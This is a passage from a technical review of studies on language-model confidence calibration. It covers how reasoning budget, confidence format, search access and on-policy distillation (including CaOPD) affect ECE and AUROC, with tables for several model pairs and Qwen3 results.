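Mei and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet low, medium and high reasoning budgets. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy averaged over the two models rose by 10.8 points between the low and high budgets, and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, the accuracy gain alone would have lowered ECE by 10.8 points, so average confidence probably rose by about 5 points. On SimpleQA's factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE increased.

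Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model had answered wrongly at every budget. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude between the low and high budgets. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more confident in their errors.

The comparison uses the same questions at both budgets, but a well-calibrated model could produce the same result. Suppose a model cannot tell which problems it will solve, and it solves 50% of them with a low budget and 60% with a high one. If it states a confidence of 0.5 and then 0.6 on every problem, it is perfectly calibrated at both budgets, yet its confidence in the problems it always fails has risen by 10 percentage points. The result is most worrying on SimpleQA, where accuracy hardly improved.

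The effect of extra reasoning on calibration also depends on its purpose. When Mei and colleagues asked a fresh copy of a model to find flaws in the first copy's reasoning, ECE on SimpleQA fell for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but rose for Claude, which became more confident. A neutral request to review the reasoning slightly increased average ECE.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC had labelled its confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the models had to guess the label. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% correctly without reasoning and 45.0% with a small reasoning budget. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

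Gemini also rated the statements as more certain than the experts did. This bias grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with 384 reasoning tokens. On a similar test about causes of cancer, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. The study does not directly contradict Yoon and colleagues, because it measured Gemini's estimates of the experts' confidence rather than the probabilities it gave that its own answers were right.

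### Whether difficulty explains the conflict

Question difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement between Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues. Reasoning can lower ECE on hard questions by helping a model solve them, as on GPQA. But if the model lacks the necessary fact, more reasoning may only produce a more persuasive argument for a wrong answer. All of Mei and colleagues' models scored below 40% on SimpleQA, while accuracy on most of Yoon and colleagues' factual tests was between 45% and 82%.

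Yoon and colleagues mainly compare models that reason at length with models that don't, whereas Mei and colleagues increase the amount of reasoning in models that already reason. When Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve further. The first stretch of reasoning may therefore improve calibration more than later ones. Training also matters, since Wang and colleagues found that CalibSFT gave a lower ECE on AIME 2026 than RLCR alone at every token budget.

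The way a model reports its confidence has a large effect on its measured calibration, which the headline results don't show. Mei and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 100. When Yoon and colleagues tried a similar format as a robustness check, most of the ECE advantage in their results disappeared. The table shows results on NonambigQA, the harder of their factual datasets, with the non-reasoning model first in each pair.

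| Model pair | Accuracy | ECE, ten categories | ECE, plain number | AUROC, ten categories | AUROC, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill-Qwen | 52 / 49% | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.77 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 64 / 57% | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.78 |
| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 51 / 45% | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.80 |

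(Accuracy is for the version with ten categories and differed by less than 2 points in the other.)

With plain numbers, the reasoning model had a higher ECE in two of the three pairs. Its AUROC was higher in all three pairs under both formats, usually by more with plain numbers. On these questions, reasoning consistently helped the models rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but whether it also improved calibration depended on the format. Reporting only ECE could therefore suggest that reasoning harms calibration and hide an improvement in the model's ability to recognise errors.

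### Access to a search engine

Search gives a model more evidence without changing the model itself. In the test of IPCC statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 89.3% of the experts' labels correctly with search and 48.7% with reasoning alone. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 88.3% and 45.0%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence may limit performance more than reasoning does.

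Search may have produced such a large gain simply by finding the labels. The IPCC reports are public and give the label in brackets at the end of each statement, and Lacombe and colleagues do not report checking whether searches returned these labelled statements. A small classifier with 355 million parameters, trained on labelled statements from the same reports, reached 53.7% without search, which was better than any of the reasoning models. The larger models therefore did worse partly because they were less familiar with how the IPCC assigns its labels.

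Even a real gain in accuracy would not show that search improves a model's confidence in its own answers. The modified HotpotQA tests address that question more directly because they vary the evidence and keep the calibration reward fixed. After RLCR training, all three of Tan and colleagues' models were less confident relative to their accuracy when they had the useful passages, but their AUROC was also lower.

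### Distillation from a better-informed teacher

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and then learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token in it. The teacher is the same model as the student, but is also given extra information, such as a correct solution.

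The teacher's confidence is then wrong for the student. Suppose that the student solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and in 95% when it can see a solution. A confidence of 0.95 is accurate for the teacher but 75 points too high for the student, which will have no solution to look at when someone uses it. Let μ(X) be the student's chance of solving problem X, and let μ<sub>T</sub>(X, Z) be the teacher's chance with extra information Z. If the information never lowers the expected chance of success and raises it on some problems, then:

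$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z) - \mu(X)\bigr] > 0$$

Zhang and colleagues propose CaOPD as a remedy. The student attempts each problem several times, and its success rate replaces the confidence stated in both its own answer and the teacher's extra information. The student still learns reasoning from the teacher, but it learns how confident to be from its own success rate. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. "Strict ranking" is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties.

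| Task and training | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science: before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Science: ordinary distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Science: CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Tool use: before distillation | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Tool use: ordinary distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.32 | 0.09 |
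| Tool use: CaOPD | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Ordinary distillation narrowed the overconfidence gap in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it widens the gap. On science questions, confidence rose by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, so the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. Average confidence also rose in every other case, across both models, both tasks and both forms of distillation, and the gap narrowed each time because accuracy rose more. On tool use, strict ranking fell from 0.40 to 0.09 because the model now gave nearly all its answers the same confidence. Distillation would still seem to have improved the model's self-knowledge if judged by ECE alone.

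The comparison between ordinary distillation and CaOPD is much cleaner, since accuracy on science questions differed by less than a point. CaOPD lowered ECE by 0.22 and raised strict ranking by 0.21, but it was still underconfident by 11.8 points on science. On tool use, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, yet its ECE was 0.23, so overconfidence and underconfidence must have cancelled out. Some of the benefit carried over to a new subject. A model trained on tool use and tested on chemistry had an ECE of 0.36 with CaOPD and 0.60 with ordinary distillation.

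Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. After ordinary distillation, average confidence was close to 1 at every size, even though larger models were more accurate. After CaOPD, confidence rose with accuracy. Greater ability therefore did not correct the models' confidence, but changing the training target did, even in small models.

Ordinary distillation is a harsh test of whether ability improves calibration, because it also teaches the student to copy the teacher's certainty. A more neutral test would distil only the reasoning and the answer, not the confidence tokens, and then compare the student's confidence before and after distillation on problems with the same success probability.
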